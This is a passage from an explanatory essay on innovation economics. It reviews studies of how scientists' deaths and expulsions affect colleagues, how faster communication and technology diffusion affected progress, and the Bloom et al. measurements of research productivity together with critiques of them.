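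This is consistent with the knot-tying experiment. There is one right way to tie a given knot, so a learner gains from seeing it several times and loses nothing if everybody does the same. The remedy game rewarded variety because players needed both lines before they could combine them. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* reports a related result from a mathematical model. In the model, populations build up different sets of tools and migrants then bring them together, which leads to inventions that neither population would have made alone. When migration is rare, some of these gains can be temporary.

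Derex and Boyd designed the game so that players would benefit from combining the two lines, and nobody knows how often real technologies work that way. If many do, faster communication would spread each discovery sooner but leave fewer researchers trying different approaches. Six people who all copy the same leader are repeating each other's work, which is the duplication effect that lowers λ in Charles Jones's equation.

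## What happens when skilled people die or leave

The island groups that lost bone tools or seagoing canoes were small and had no written records. Modern science has millions of researchers, who publish most of what they find. If a skilled person's death still does lasting damage there, the people left behind should make less progress afterwards. Economists have tested this by studying what happened after scientists died early and after the Nazi government expelled scientists from German universities.

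### Finding a fair comparison

A sudden death is a good natural experiment for measuring how much scientists help their colleagues, because it ends a collaboration for reasons that have nothing to do with the research. Comparing researchers who have brilliant colleagues with researchers who don't would prove little, since good scientists choose to work with each other and those with brilliant coauthors would probably publish more even without them. Studying ordinary partings isn't much better, because people often stop working together when a project is going badly.

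Comparing survivors' output before and after the death would still be misleading, because scientists' output usually rises early in their careers and falls later. Economists therefore match each survivor with a similar scientist whose collaborator did not die. Suppose the survivors go from 10 papers a year to 9, while the matched scientists go from 10 to 9.8 over the same years. The survivors would have lost 0.2 papers a year anyway, so the death accounts for the other 0.8, a fall of about 8 percent.

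This method, *difference-in-differences*, works only if both groups would have followed the same path without the death. Nobody can observe that directly, but economists can check whether the groups were on the same path before the death.

### Coauthors of eminent scientists

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) starts with 10,349 leading American life scientists, picked for their funding, citations, patents or honours. Of these, 248 died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research. The study leaves out 136 whose colleagues could have seen the death coming, since a dying scientist may have time to hand over projects, and keeps the 112 who died suddenly.

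These scientists had written papers with 5,267 people who held posts at US medical schools. After a scientist died, the coauthors' output, weighted toward papers in often-cited journals, fell by about 8 percent compared with that of matched scientists. The gap took three or four years to become clear and did not close. When the economists gave the matched scientists' collaborators invented dates of death, they found no effect, as expected if the method works.

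Part of the loss was papers that the survivors could no longer write with the star. But even excluding joint papers, the survivors' output fell by about 5 percent. Most of them weren't in the middle of a project with the star, and on average their last joint paper was nine years old.

Surviving coauthors lost more when they worked on topics similar to the star's. The estimates imply a fall of about 17 percent for the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, and about 6 percent for the rest. Working at the same institution made no clear difference. Losing the star's help with grants and introductions doesn't seem to be the main reason for the fall, because survivors didn't lose more when the star had connections to the panels that award federal grants. The star's former trainees didn't lose more than other coauthors, either.

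Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the survivors had lost a source of ideas. They call their evidence circumstantial because they couldn't test every kind of favour, such as influence with journal editors.

### Inventors who lose a partner

Losing an eminent scientist may do more damage than losing an ordinary one. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) studied more typical researchers by linking US patents to tax records. They identified 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger and matched each with a living inventor who was born in the same year and had applied for the same number of patents. They then compared the co-inventors of the two groups, about 14,000 people on each side.

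Eight years after the death, survivors were producing 15 percent fewer patents (weighted by citations) than they otherwise would have, and earning 4 percent less, or about $7,000 a year. The losses built up gradually, partly because inventions take time and earlier joint work kept bringing in patents and income. The records don't give causes of death, and some of the deaths were probably expected, but the results were similar when the economists left out people who had ever claimed a tax deduction for high medical expenses.

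The economists found no comparable loss among inventors who had worked for the same employer as the dead inventor but never invented anything with them. The loss was largest for survivors who had worked with the dead inventor a lot. Most of their loss was in joint inventions, and their other patents fell much less.

Jaravel and colleagues attribute this to what two people learn about working together over several projects. A newcomer with the same training as the dead inventor would lack this tacit knowledge because it is specific to the pair. Inventors also seem slow to replace such partnerships. Even in the comparison group, where nobody had lost a partner, people made only about a quarter of their later patents with new co-inventors.

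### The scientists Germany expelled

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to dismiss civil servants who were of Jewish descent or political opponents. Professors were civil servants, and German universities lost about 15 percent of their physicists, chemists and mathematicians. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematics professors, while many departments lost nobody. Because the dismissals were not based on research quality, economists can compare the departments that lost people with those that didn't. Fabian Waldinger has used this comparison to study how the losses affected students, colleagues and whole departments.

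The dismissals seriously harmed students. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger followed people who earned doctorates in mathematics before and after 1933, and measured the quality of their professors by citations. Students in a department one standard deviation better (roughly the gap between a good department and an average one) were 13 percentage points more likely to publish their thesis in a leading journal and 10 points more likely to become full professors. Students could still read the dismissed professors' books and papers, but they had lost the people who could show them how to do research.

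*Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2008) reports that colleagues who had only shared a department with the dismissed scientists did not become less productive, but coauthors did. Jaravel and colleagues collect Waldinger's estimates for coauthors and Alexander Oettl's estimate for the coauthors of star immunologists. The table lists these beside the two American studies described above.

| Person lost | People who became less productive | Fall in output |
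|---|---|---|
| Eminent US life scientist | Coauthors | 8% |
| Star immunologist | Coauthors | 16% |
| US inventor | Co-inventors | 15% after eight years |
| German physicist | Coauthors | 13% |
| German chemist | Coauthors | 16.5% |

The figures are surprisingly close for such different people and periods, though they aren't strictly comparable because some count papers and others count patents. In both Germany and the United States, the loss harmed the work of people who had worked with the lost person, but not of those who had only worked nearby.

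Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared how the Nazi dismissal of scientists and the Allied bombing of university buildings affected research. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10 percent of its buildings lowered it by 0.05. The bombed departments had recovered by the 1960s, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, nearly half a century after the dismissals.

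Whole departments declined even though the remaining professors were as productive as before. This is because a department that expels its best people loses their work and then has trouble attracting equally good successors. Waldinger found that the quality of new appointments fell, especially in departments that had lost star professors.

Equipment may matter more today than it did in the 1940s. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, studied scientists whose laboratories had suffered fires, floods or explosions. Those who lost only general-purpose equipment soon recovered. Those who lost specialised equipment or materials they had built up over years published less for a long time. So the losses that lasted were of trained scientists, good partnerships and custom-made instruments, all of which take years to build.

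### The countries that took them in

Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad, so Germany's loss was larger than the world's. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger measured what the United States gained by comparing American patents in the émigré chemists' fields with those in the fields of other German chemists. American inventors' patenting rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields.

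The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. To check this, the economists also used the fields of all dismissed chemists, including those who never reached America, and again found a substantial increase. The increase came mostly from new people entering the émigrés' fields. Inventors already in those fields did not become more productive.

George Borjas and Kirk Doran found a much less favorable outcome in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the collapse, about a third of them to the United States. Soviet mathematics was strong in some fields, such as partial differential equations, and weak in others. American mathematicians whose work overlapped with Soviet work then published less than other American mathematicians. They were also more likely to move to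 lower-ranked universities or stop publishing, and less likely to write an outstanding paper. The émigrés' papers filled the gap, but total output did not grow much.

The most likely reason for the difference is the number of jobs. American universities had a limited number of posts in mathematics, so a Soviet mathematician who got one often kept an American out, whereas chemical firms could hire more people if a new field looked profitable. Where posts are scarce, an extra expert raises total output by less than they produce themselves. By the same reasoning, a death should reduce total output by less than the dead person produced, because it frees a post for somebody else.

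### Newcomers after a star's death

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea. Earlier studies of the deaths of star scientists had followed the stars' collaborators. This one covered everyone working on the same topics, including people who had never worked with the star.

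The economists studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61. They divided each scientist's work into narrow subfields, starting with each paper from the five years before the death on which the scientist was last author (usually the head of the laboratory). An algorithm then found other papers on similar topics, using keywords, titles and abstracts but ignoring who had written or cited them. For example, a 1998 paper by the biologist Ira Herskowitz on how yeast forms spores led to a subfield with 72 related papers. The economists compared the resulting 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 matched subfields whose stars were still alive.

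After the death, the star's former coauthors published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, and everyone else published 8.6 percent more. The increase affects the total more because former coauthors had written only about 11 percent of the papers. Their decline removes about 2 percent of a subfield's papers, while the increase among everyone else adds nearly 8 percent. The direct estimate for the total is a rise of about 5 percent, but it is too imprecise to rule out no change.

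All these figures exclude the star's own papers. That makes sense for measuring how others respond, but it leaves out the most obvious loss. A subfield could have fewer papers than before even if everyone else wrote 5 percent more.

The extra papers came mainly from outsiders, not from the star's rivals within the subfield. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on more recent research, and few of them built on the star's work. The number of highly cited papers rose most. The newcomers generally added new approaches without overturning old ones, so the renewal was milder than the kind Planck had in mind.

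Few stars were in a position to block outsiders while they were alive. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on federal grant panels, and another three edited journals. The effect was largest for the most eminent stars, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were unwilling to challenge such a prominent person. Fewer newcomers seem to have entered subfields where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels or held a large share of the funding, but this is only a correlation, and parts of it could be due to chance.

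### Loss and renewal

More good papers in a star's subfield do not necessarily mean more progress overall. The newcomers wrote less in the fields they came from, so their total output did not increase. If some of them left subfields in the comparison group, that group would have shrunk, and the 8.6 percent would overstate the gain. Science as a whole benefited only if the new work was more valuable than the work they gave up. The citations make that plausible, but nobody can observe the papers they would otherwise have written, and Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw policy conclusions.

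Most of the renewal followed the deaths of relatively young star scientists. For older stars, the effect was small and uncertain, perhaps because outsiders had already stopped worrying about stars near the end of their careers. But the gains were largest in subfields where the star's work had been losing momentum, which fits the idea that some stars hold a subject back.

Older scientists may resist new ideas less than Planck thought. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond found in *Planck's Principle* (1978) that age explained less than a tenth of the variation in how quickly British scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published his theory.

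But age does seem to affect the kind of work people do. In *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (2022), Haochuan Cui, Lingfei Wu and James Evans used publication records to follow millions of scientists through their careers. As scientists got older, they cited older work, and their papers were less likely to be cited in place of earlier ones. The change was slower among those who moved to a new field or institution, or worked with younger people.

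This matters because scientists are retiring later. *Why the US Science and Engineering Workforce Is Aging Rapidly* (David Blau and Bruce Weinberg, 2017) reports that the average age of American scientists and engineers rose from 45.1 in 1993 to 48.6 in 2010. One reason is that, since 1994, US universities have not been allowed to make professors retire at a fixed age.

A death removes a person's skills and ends their dominance of a subject, but a star who changed topics or stopped running a large laboratory could make room for newcomers and still answer former colleagues' questions. The benefits newcomers bring are therefore weak evidence that science needs its members to die. The harm to collaborators is also better established than the benefit to science, since it appears in several countries and periods, while the evidence for the benefit comes mainly from one large study of American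 life scientists. Fields that depend on shared equipment, such as particle accelerators, might work differently because the people who control the equipment can choose the successors.

### From one death to a whole society

There are several reasons not to treat the 8 or 15 percent that collaborators lose as the share that civilisation loses when people die.

Early deaths are rare. The 248 in *Superstar Extinction* occurred over 25 years, or about ten a year. The stars in the final sample had 47 known coauthors on average. If each coauthor loses 8 percent of their output, each death reduces output by as much as losing about four coauthors would. Even if every loss were permanent, the lost output after thirty years of such deaths would equal that of about 1,100 people. That is about half a percent of the faculty at US medical schools, which had more than 200,000 members by 2015. Deaths of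 less eminent scientists would add to the loss, as would the stars' own lost work, but newcomers would make up for some of it.

A larger problem is that these studies cannot measure how much output is lost to ordinary turnover. Difference-in-differences removes anything that affects both groups equally, and the matched scientists also have colleagues who retire and spend years training students to replace them. Suppose this routine turnover halved the output of every scientist in the world. The studies would still find that scientists who lost a colleague to sudden death publish 8 percent less than the matched group. To measure the full effect of mortality, economists would need to compare our world with one in which researchers keep their skills and never have to be replaced.

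The estimates also don't measure the effect of many people dying at once. After a single death, survivors can look for new partners, and outsiders can move in from other fields. If half the scientists in every field died, there would be fewer partners and no unaffected fields to supply newcomers. The damage per death could be much greater, as it apparently was in the Polar Inuit epidemic. Expulsions are closer to this case than single deaths, but even in 1933 most German scientists kept their posts, and science continued in other countries.

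If Charles Jones's equation is right, even a large one-off loss affecting every researcher would lower the stock of ideas but not its long-run growth rate. With λ at 1 and β at 3 as before, if every researcher became permanently 8 percent less productive, the stock would end up only about 2.7 percent below its previous path.

Deaths can explain why growth has not accelerated only if they do more damage as knowledge accumulates. This could happen because teams are getting larger. The death of an inventor with ten partners ends more partnerships than the death of one with two, and a narrow specialist may be harder to replace than a generalist. But a specialist also takes a smaller part of the field's knowledge with them, and a larger team has more people who can carry on. An average over several decades of deaths can't show which effect is stronger. To find out, economists would have to compare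 the damage from similar deaths in earlier and later decades, or in fields with more and less to learn.

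## What happens when knowledge travels faster or slower

When scientists die, others lose the know-how that only those scientists had. Distance, cost, war and secrecy can also cut researchers off from living colleagues. Over the last two centuries, cheap post and then the telegraph, telephone and internet have made distance and cost much smaller obstacles. If slow communication had been the main limit on progress, growth should have sped up.

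### How much a second of speech can carry

Even over a perfect telephone line, people can talk only so fast. For *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) recorded 170 people reading the same 15 short texts aloud in 17 languages, and counted their syllables per second. They also used large collections of written words in each language to calculate, in bits, how hard it is to guess a syllable from the one before it in the same word. A syllable carries one bit if guessing it is like choosing between two equally likely options, and five bits if it is like choosing among 32.

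A syllable carries about 4.8 bits of information in Basque and 8.0 in Vietnamese, but people generally speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less information. As a result, the rate of information in speech differs fairly little between languages and averages about 39 bits a second. An hour of speech comes to about 140,000 bits, which a 100-megabit internet connection can carry in just over a thousandth of a second.

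The 39 bits per second is an average for people reading aloud at their normal speed, so it is not the fastest rate anyone could follow. Coupé and colleagues also did not measure meaning, and the number of bits in a message can greatly understate what a listener gets from it. A bit only helps a listener choose among possibilities they already have in mind. If two people shared a numbered list of about 550 billion items, 39 bits could identify any one of them, however long the item was.

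Shared training works a little like such a list. A physicist can take about two seconds to tell a colleague to use a "Rogowski profile", and the colleague will know that this means a set of equations for the shape of an electrode. Most people wouldn't understand the term. Experts can therefore exchange ideas much faster than the figure suggests, but only after years of learning what the terms mean.

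### Building a laser from instructions

Some of the knowledge experts share is tacit. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) followed seven British laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had built the first one in 1968 and kept it a military secret until announcing it in 1970. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

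Nobody Collins spoke to had got the laser to work using written sources alone, although several had tried and there were many papers on the subject. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned another laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with it. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

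In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what a circuit diagram leaves out. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor to store electric charge. Visitors to a working laboratory would see it hanging in a metal frame, close to the top electrode. People who had only the diagram would naturally put it on the bench, but the longer wire this requires would stop the laser from working.

The experts didn't know which details mattered, so they couldn't have written better instructions. One laboratory passed on the equations for the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another filed them roughly into shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

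Rivalry slowed the spread of knowledge further. Scientists rarely refused a visit, but some answered only the questions that visitors thought to ask. One said he had told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Helping others also took up the experts' time. One of the inventors travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and said that requests for lectures and conference appearances had stopped his own development work for a year.

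The TEA laser isn't typical of all science, because Collins chose a new experimental technique, where tacit knowledge is easy to see. But the delay can also be much longer. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. Western researchers didn't manage to repeat them until 1999, about 20 years later, and Collins attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge.

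### War, postage, books and air fares

The First World War separated scientists who had been reading each other's work. It delayed journals and stopped international conferences, and afterwards Allied scientists boycotted their colleagues from Germany and its allies. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, found that the share of citations going to recent work from the other side fell by about 85 percent. Citations to the other side's prewar work did not fall in the same way, so scientists probably left out the new work because they hadn't seen it rather than because they refused to cite the other side.

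To measure the damage, the economists compared fields that had relied on the other side's best research with fields that had relied on research from home. American biochemists, for example, had depended more on foreign work than American biologists. After 1914, the number of papers biochemists published fell by about 30 percent relative to biologists. The result held when the economists left out chemists, who did the most weapons research. The affected scientists also had not died in unusual numbers.

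Access to the most-cited papers mattered most. Scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of papers by citations lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 percent. Separation also made research on the two sides less alike. Variety can help, as it did in the game where partly connected groups found the best remedies. But the scientists who had lost access introduced fewer new concepts and did less work that earned Nobel nominations, so any benefit from variety was smaller than the loss.

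Britain's postal reform of 1840 made it cheaper to exchange knowledge. Postage had depended on distance, and a three-sheet letter from London to Edinburgh had cost 39½ pence, or 10 to 20 percent of a professor's daily pay. The new "penny post" cut this to two pence. The number of letters doubled within a year, from 73 million to 151 million.

Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues (2022), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, tracked who cited whom in the Royal Society's journal from 1830 to 1849. Citations rose most between scientists whose postage had fallen most. The postal reform removed about 70 percent of the drop in citations that had come with distance-based postage. Towns that gained more from cheap letters also later produced more patents, even after accounting for the new railways. In the United States, Acemoglu, Moscona and Robinson (2016), in *State Capacity and American Technology*, found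 that patenting rose sharply in counties after post offices opened there. This is weaker evidence about communication, because a new post office could also be a sign of more effective government.

In 1942 the US government let American publishers reprint German science books without the copyright owners' permission, and the average price of these books fell by 25 percent. Biasi and Moser (2021), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, compared how often authors writing in English and in other languages cited these books. They also compared the German books with Swiss ones, because Switzerland was neutral and its copyrights remained in force. English-language citations to the German books rose by 67 percent. That was only about 0.2 extra citations per book each year, according to the American Economic Association's *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021).

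By 1956 the reprinted books had reached poor libraries as well as rich ones, while the Swiss books were still concentrated at Yale and Chicago. In an earlier version of the study, Biasi and Moser report that patents using knowledge from the reprinted books rose by 15 percent. The benefit was larger in mathematics than in chemistry, where researchers also needed laboratories. It also came slowly. Library cards show that scientists began borrowing the books around 1946, and first loans peaked around 1955, thirteen years after the programme began.

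Cheaper travel still increased scientific collaboration after researchers had e-mail. Christian Catalini, Christian Fons-Rosen and Patrick Gaulé (2020), in *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?*, studied American chemists before and after a low-cost airline opened routes between their cities. Collaborations between the connected places rose by 30 to 110 percent, depending on the estimate, and included more novel and higher-quality projects. This fits Collins's finding that people can pass on some skills only when they meet.

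The printing press was a much larger change, but the evidence on it is less direct. Jeremiah Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, found that European cities that had a press before 1500 grew 60 percent faster over the next century than similar cities without one. They had not been growing faster before. Printing spread outwards from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz to check that printers hadn't just chosen cities with good prospects. He measured growth by population, though, and some of the new residents would otherwise have lived in other towns. Income per person in Western Europe kept growing very slowly for three more centuries, so printing did not quickly bring modern growth.

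### How long countries take to adopt a technology

New knowledge raises income only when people use it. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates arrival dates for 15 technologies in up to 166 countries over two centuries. Records often start after people had begun using a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the starting date from how its use grew later. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

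Newer technologies spread sooner. The average lag was more than a century for steam and motor ships, but less than a decade for the internet. The lags began to shorten long before computers, so digital communication can't be the only cause.

However, Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018) that while poor countries had become quicker to adopt new technologies relative to rich ones, they had fallen further behind in how much they used them. A country can import its first computers quickly and still take decades to train people, build power lines and reorganise firms around them.

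Reducing the lag before a country adopts new technology speeds up its growth only while the lag is shrinking. Suppose a country uses technology from 45 years ago, and the frontier advances by 2 percent a year. If the lag shrinks to 15 years over the course of a century, the country makes 130 years of the frontier's progress in 100 years, so it grows by 2.6 percent a year. Growth then returns to 2 percent. The leading country gains nothing directly, because it was already using the latest technology.

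### Why growth did not speed up

Before 1866, news took about ten days to cross the Atlantic by steamship. The telegraph cable laid that year cut this to a day or less, and the telephone and internet eventually made long conversations across the ocean cheap. US growth remained close to 2 percent a year throughout.

The studies above are consistent with this because, like the studies of scientists' deaths, they compare one group with another and can't measure total progress. For example, cheap postage could have raised patenting in some towns just by drawing inventors away from others, and the comparison would miss any gain that all towns shared.

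One possible explanation is that people could not absorb knowledge any faster. Suppose researchers in London and New York build on each other's results, and each needs 180 days to understand the latest result, test an idea and write it up. The table shows how faster messages shorten this loop's generation time.

| How results travel | Days in transit | Days per round | Rounds in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
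| Sailing ship | 30 | 210 | 17.4 |
| Steamship | 10 | 190 | 19.2 |
| Telegraph | 1 | 181 | 20.2 |
| E-mail | 0 | 180 | 20.3 |

Going from the steamship to e-mail adds only about 6 percent more rounds, even though messages arrive almost at once, because understanding and testing limit the pace in this example. Finding the right paper has probably become harder. Iaria and colleagues argue that the main difficulty in access today is picking out the best work from the millions of papers published every year. More messages can also mean more time spent coordinating.

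But absorption can't have been the only limit. If scientists in 1914 had already had more to read than they could use, losing foreign journals would have done little harm. There are also far more researchers now, who can absorb far more in total, yet growth has not risen. So limited absorption explains why each new improvement in communication adds less than the last, but not why growth has been steady.

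Faster sharing may instead have kept growth from slowing as ideas became harder to find. This is hard to test because nobody can observe the last century without telephones, but the boycott gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. A scientist whose output fell by 30 percent needs a 43 percent increase to recover, so we can suppose that modern communication made every researcher 43 percent more productive. This is a high estimate, because the 30 percent drop came from fields that depended heavily on foreign work.

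In Charles Jones's equation, with λ at 1, this would have the same effect as 43 percent more researchers, or about half a doubling. US research effort has doubled about four and a half times since the 1930s. On these figures, faster communication helped offset the rising difficulty of research, but much less than the increase in research effort did. To help as much, it would have had to make each researcher many times more productive, and none of the natural experiments found an effect close to that size.

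The remaining possibility is that faster communication brought a one-off gain. With β at 3, making researchers 43 percent more productive eventually raises the idea stock by 13 percent and leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged. Spread over 50 years, that gain adds at most about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth. Average US growth in 1870–1929 differed by more than that from growth in 1929–2007, so a gain of this size could easily go unnoticed. In Romer's equation, the same improvement would have permanently raised growth from 2 percent to almost 2.9 percent, and there is no such rise in the data.

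A one-off gain is the best of the three explanations, because it fits both the large effects in the natural experiments and the steady national growth rate. The other two can still be partly true, since limits on absorption help to explain why the gain was one-off, and any gain would have offset some of the rising difficulty while it lasted. Hanlon and colleagues note that basic science can take decades to raise productivity, so the full effect of the internet may be yet to come. Such a delay is less plausible for the telegraph, which has had more than 150 years to take effect.

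Modern researchers' output already includes whatever help they get from telephones, e-mail and online journals. So if a given amount of research produces less progress now than in the 1930s, new ideas must have become harder to find by more than that drop suggests.

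## Measurements of how hard new ideas are to find

Bloom and colleagues define *research productivity* as a growth rate, such as the yearly percentage rise in crop yields, divided by the number of researchers working to produce that growth. If 1,000 researchers raise yields by 2 percent a year, and later it takes 4,000 researchers to do the same, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level.

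Firms rarely report how many people worked on a problem, but they report what they spent. Bloom and colleagues divide this spending by the average income of American men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of researchers the firms could have hired with the money. They call these *effective researchers*. The blog Nintil, which reworked their data, gives this income as $48,450 in 1995 and $92,898 in 2015. A budget of $1 billion therefore counts as about 20,600 researchers in 1995 but only 10,800 in 2015.

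Adjusting for consumer prices instead would overstate the growth in research. Pay rises faster than prices when an economy becomes more productive, so a laboratory that employed the same 100 people for fifty years would seem to do more and more research. Dividing spending by pay keeps the count at 100. It also converts spending on equipment into the number of people who could have been hired with the same money.

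For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues measure effort by investment in research and other intellectual property, including software, books and films. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, effort rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 41-fold. Slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two of that fall, and the rest comes from extra effort that brought no extra growth. Research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country would have had to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

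### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

Alwyn Young argued that national figures could hide steady research productivity within each product, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at single fields. One was computer chips, where the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law. To measure the effort behind it, Bloom's team added up research spending at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. By 2014, each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The figure falls to 8 times if only the share of each firm's research that its patents suggest was about semiconductors is counted.

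The table gives their results for other fields. The crop figures cover research on better seeds, and the disease figures use published clinical trials as the measure of effort.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
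| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 6.3 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.8 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 2.5 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | – |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold | – |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | – |
| Firms' sales | three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | 1.1 |

The crop results depend on what counts as relevant research. When Bloom and colleagues added work on pesticides and herbicides, research productivity fell less, and for cotton it rose slightly.

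Research can also become easier before it becomes harder. Cancer research grew more productive from 1975 until the mid-1980s. Then, between 1985 and 2006, the gain from each published trial fell from more than eight years of life per 100,000 people to just over one.

The evidence from firms is weaker because it covers only companies listed on the stock market, and their sales can grow for many reasons besides new ideas. Many companies grow fast when young and slow down as they mature, which would look like falling research productivity even if ideas were as easy to find as ever. But the fall is widespread. Research productivity rose in only 12 percent of the 469 firms that Bloom and colleagues could follow across three decades.

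### How β follows from these figures

We can estimate β, the strength of diminishing returns to ideas, by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly rate of progress. When progress is steady, research effort must grow as fast as research productivity falls, so we can use the growth of effort instead. For chips, effort grew by 6.8 percent a year and density by 35 percent, so β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. In the US, research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year while the economy's productivity grew by about 1.5 percent, so β is above 3.

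Chip research therefore has much weaker diminishing returns than research in the economy as a whole. With a β of 0.2, each doubling of chip density makes the next doubling about 15 percent harder, while with a β of 3.4, each doubling of the stock of ideas makes the next more than ten times harder. Chip research still needed 18 times the effort because density doubled more than twenty times. Bloom and colleagues suggest that firms were willing to pay for this because so many industries wanted better chips.

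These values are hard to compare across fields because β depends on how we measure progress. If a chip's usefulness rose only with the square root of its transistor count, usefulness would grow half as fast as density, and the same research spending would imply a β of 0.4. Computer users have not become more productive in proportion to the number of transistors in their chips, so the low β for density probably makes chip research look more rewarding than it was.

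Bloom and colleagues also assume that λ is 1, meaning that researchers don't duplicate each other's work. If λ were ¾, the 18-fold increase in chip researchers would be equivalent to only about a 9-fold increase, and β would fall to about 0.15. The forecast for long-run growth, λn/β, would hardly change, because λ and β fall together.

### The choice of unit

The strongest criticism of these measurements came from outside academic economics. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, argue that whether ideas are getting harder to find depends on what we count as one idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but the same data also fit the assumption that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Under that second assumption, researchers in 2014 would have been about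 64,000 times as productive as those in 1971, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors a year.

Bloom and colleagues also use different units for different fields. They measure crop progress as a percentage, but progress against disease in years of life saved, because life expectancy has risen by a roughly constant number of years per decade. Guzey and colleagues object that crop yields have also risen in a roughly straight line. They calculate that if each further year of life took more ideas than the last, medical research would have become slightly more productive since 1975.

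In their reply, Bloom and colleagues agreed that ideas have no natural unit and said that their subject is exponential growth. They added that if a field needs exponentially more research just to improve by a constant amount each year, exponential growth is certainly getting harder. That is a good defence of the measurements, but not of the title *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Percentages are the right unit for explaining why progress does not explode, because the explanation depends on how the growth rate changes. But they don't measure whether the average scientist has fewer good ideas than before.

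Guzey and colleagues also reject national productivity as a measure of innovation. US productivity fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Italy's productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970. Free services barely appear in the statistics, and Wikipedia may have lowered measured output by replacing encyclopedias that people used to buy.

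These faults in the measure are serious but too small to reverse the result. If research productivity had stayed constant, growth would now exceed 40 percent a year, and nobody thinks the statistics understate growth by that much.

Guzey and colleagues looked for assumptions that would eliminate the 18-fold increase in chip research. They started from the 8-fold estimate, then supposed that half of the remaining research had nothing to do with density, that researchers had become a quarter as productive because the best people had moved to software, and that ageing firms had become half as effective. Under these assumptions, ideas had become twice as easy to find. But they made up the last three numbers to show how sensitive the estimate is, and they too find it implausible that the effort needed stayed the same. Nintil used a different selection of firms, adding the Taiwanese chip manufacturer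 TSMC to the equipment makers and leaving out companies that also design chips, and still found that effective research rose about 8-fold in only the twenty years from 1995 to 2015.

### Patents per researcher

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separates two steps that Bloom and colleagues combine. Research produces an idea, and a firm then has to turn it into output. The paper links patents to 45 years of census records on US firms. These records cover all non-farm businesses with employees, according to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, so the sample is much broader than the listed companies.

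Fort and colleagues found that the average number of patents per unit of research input had risen. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. The part of firms' growth not explained by patents declined. They conclude that innovation supports growth as much as it did four decades ago, and that growth has weakened for other reasons.

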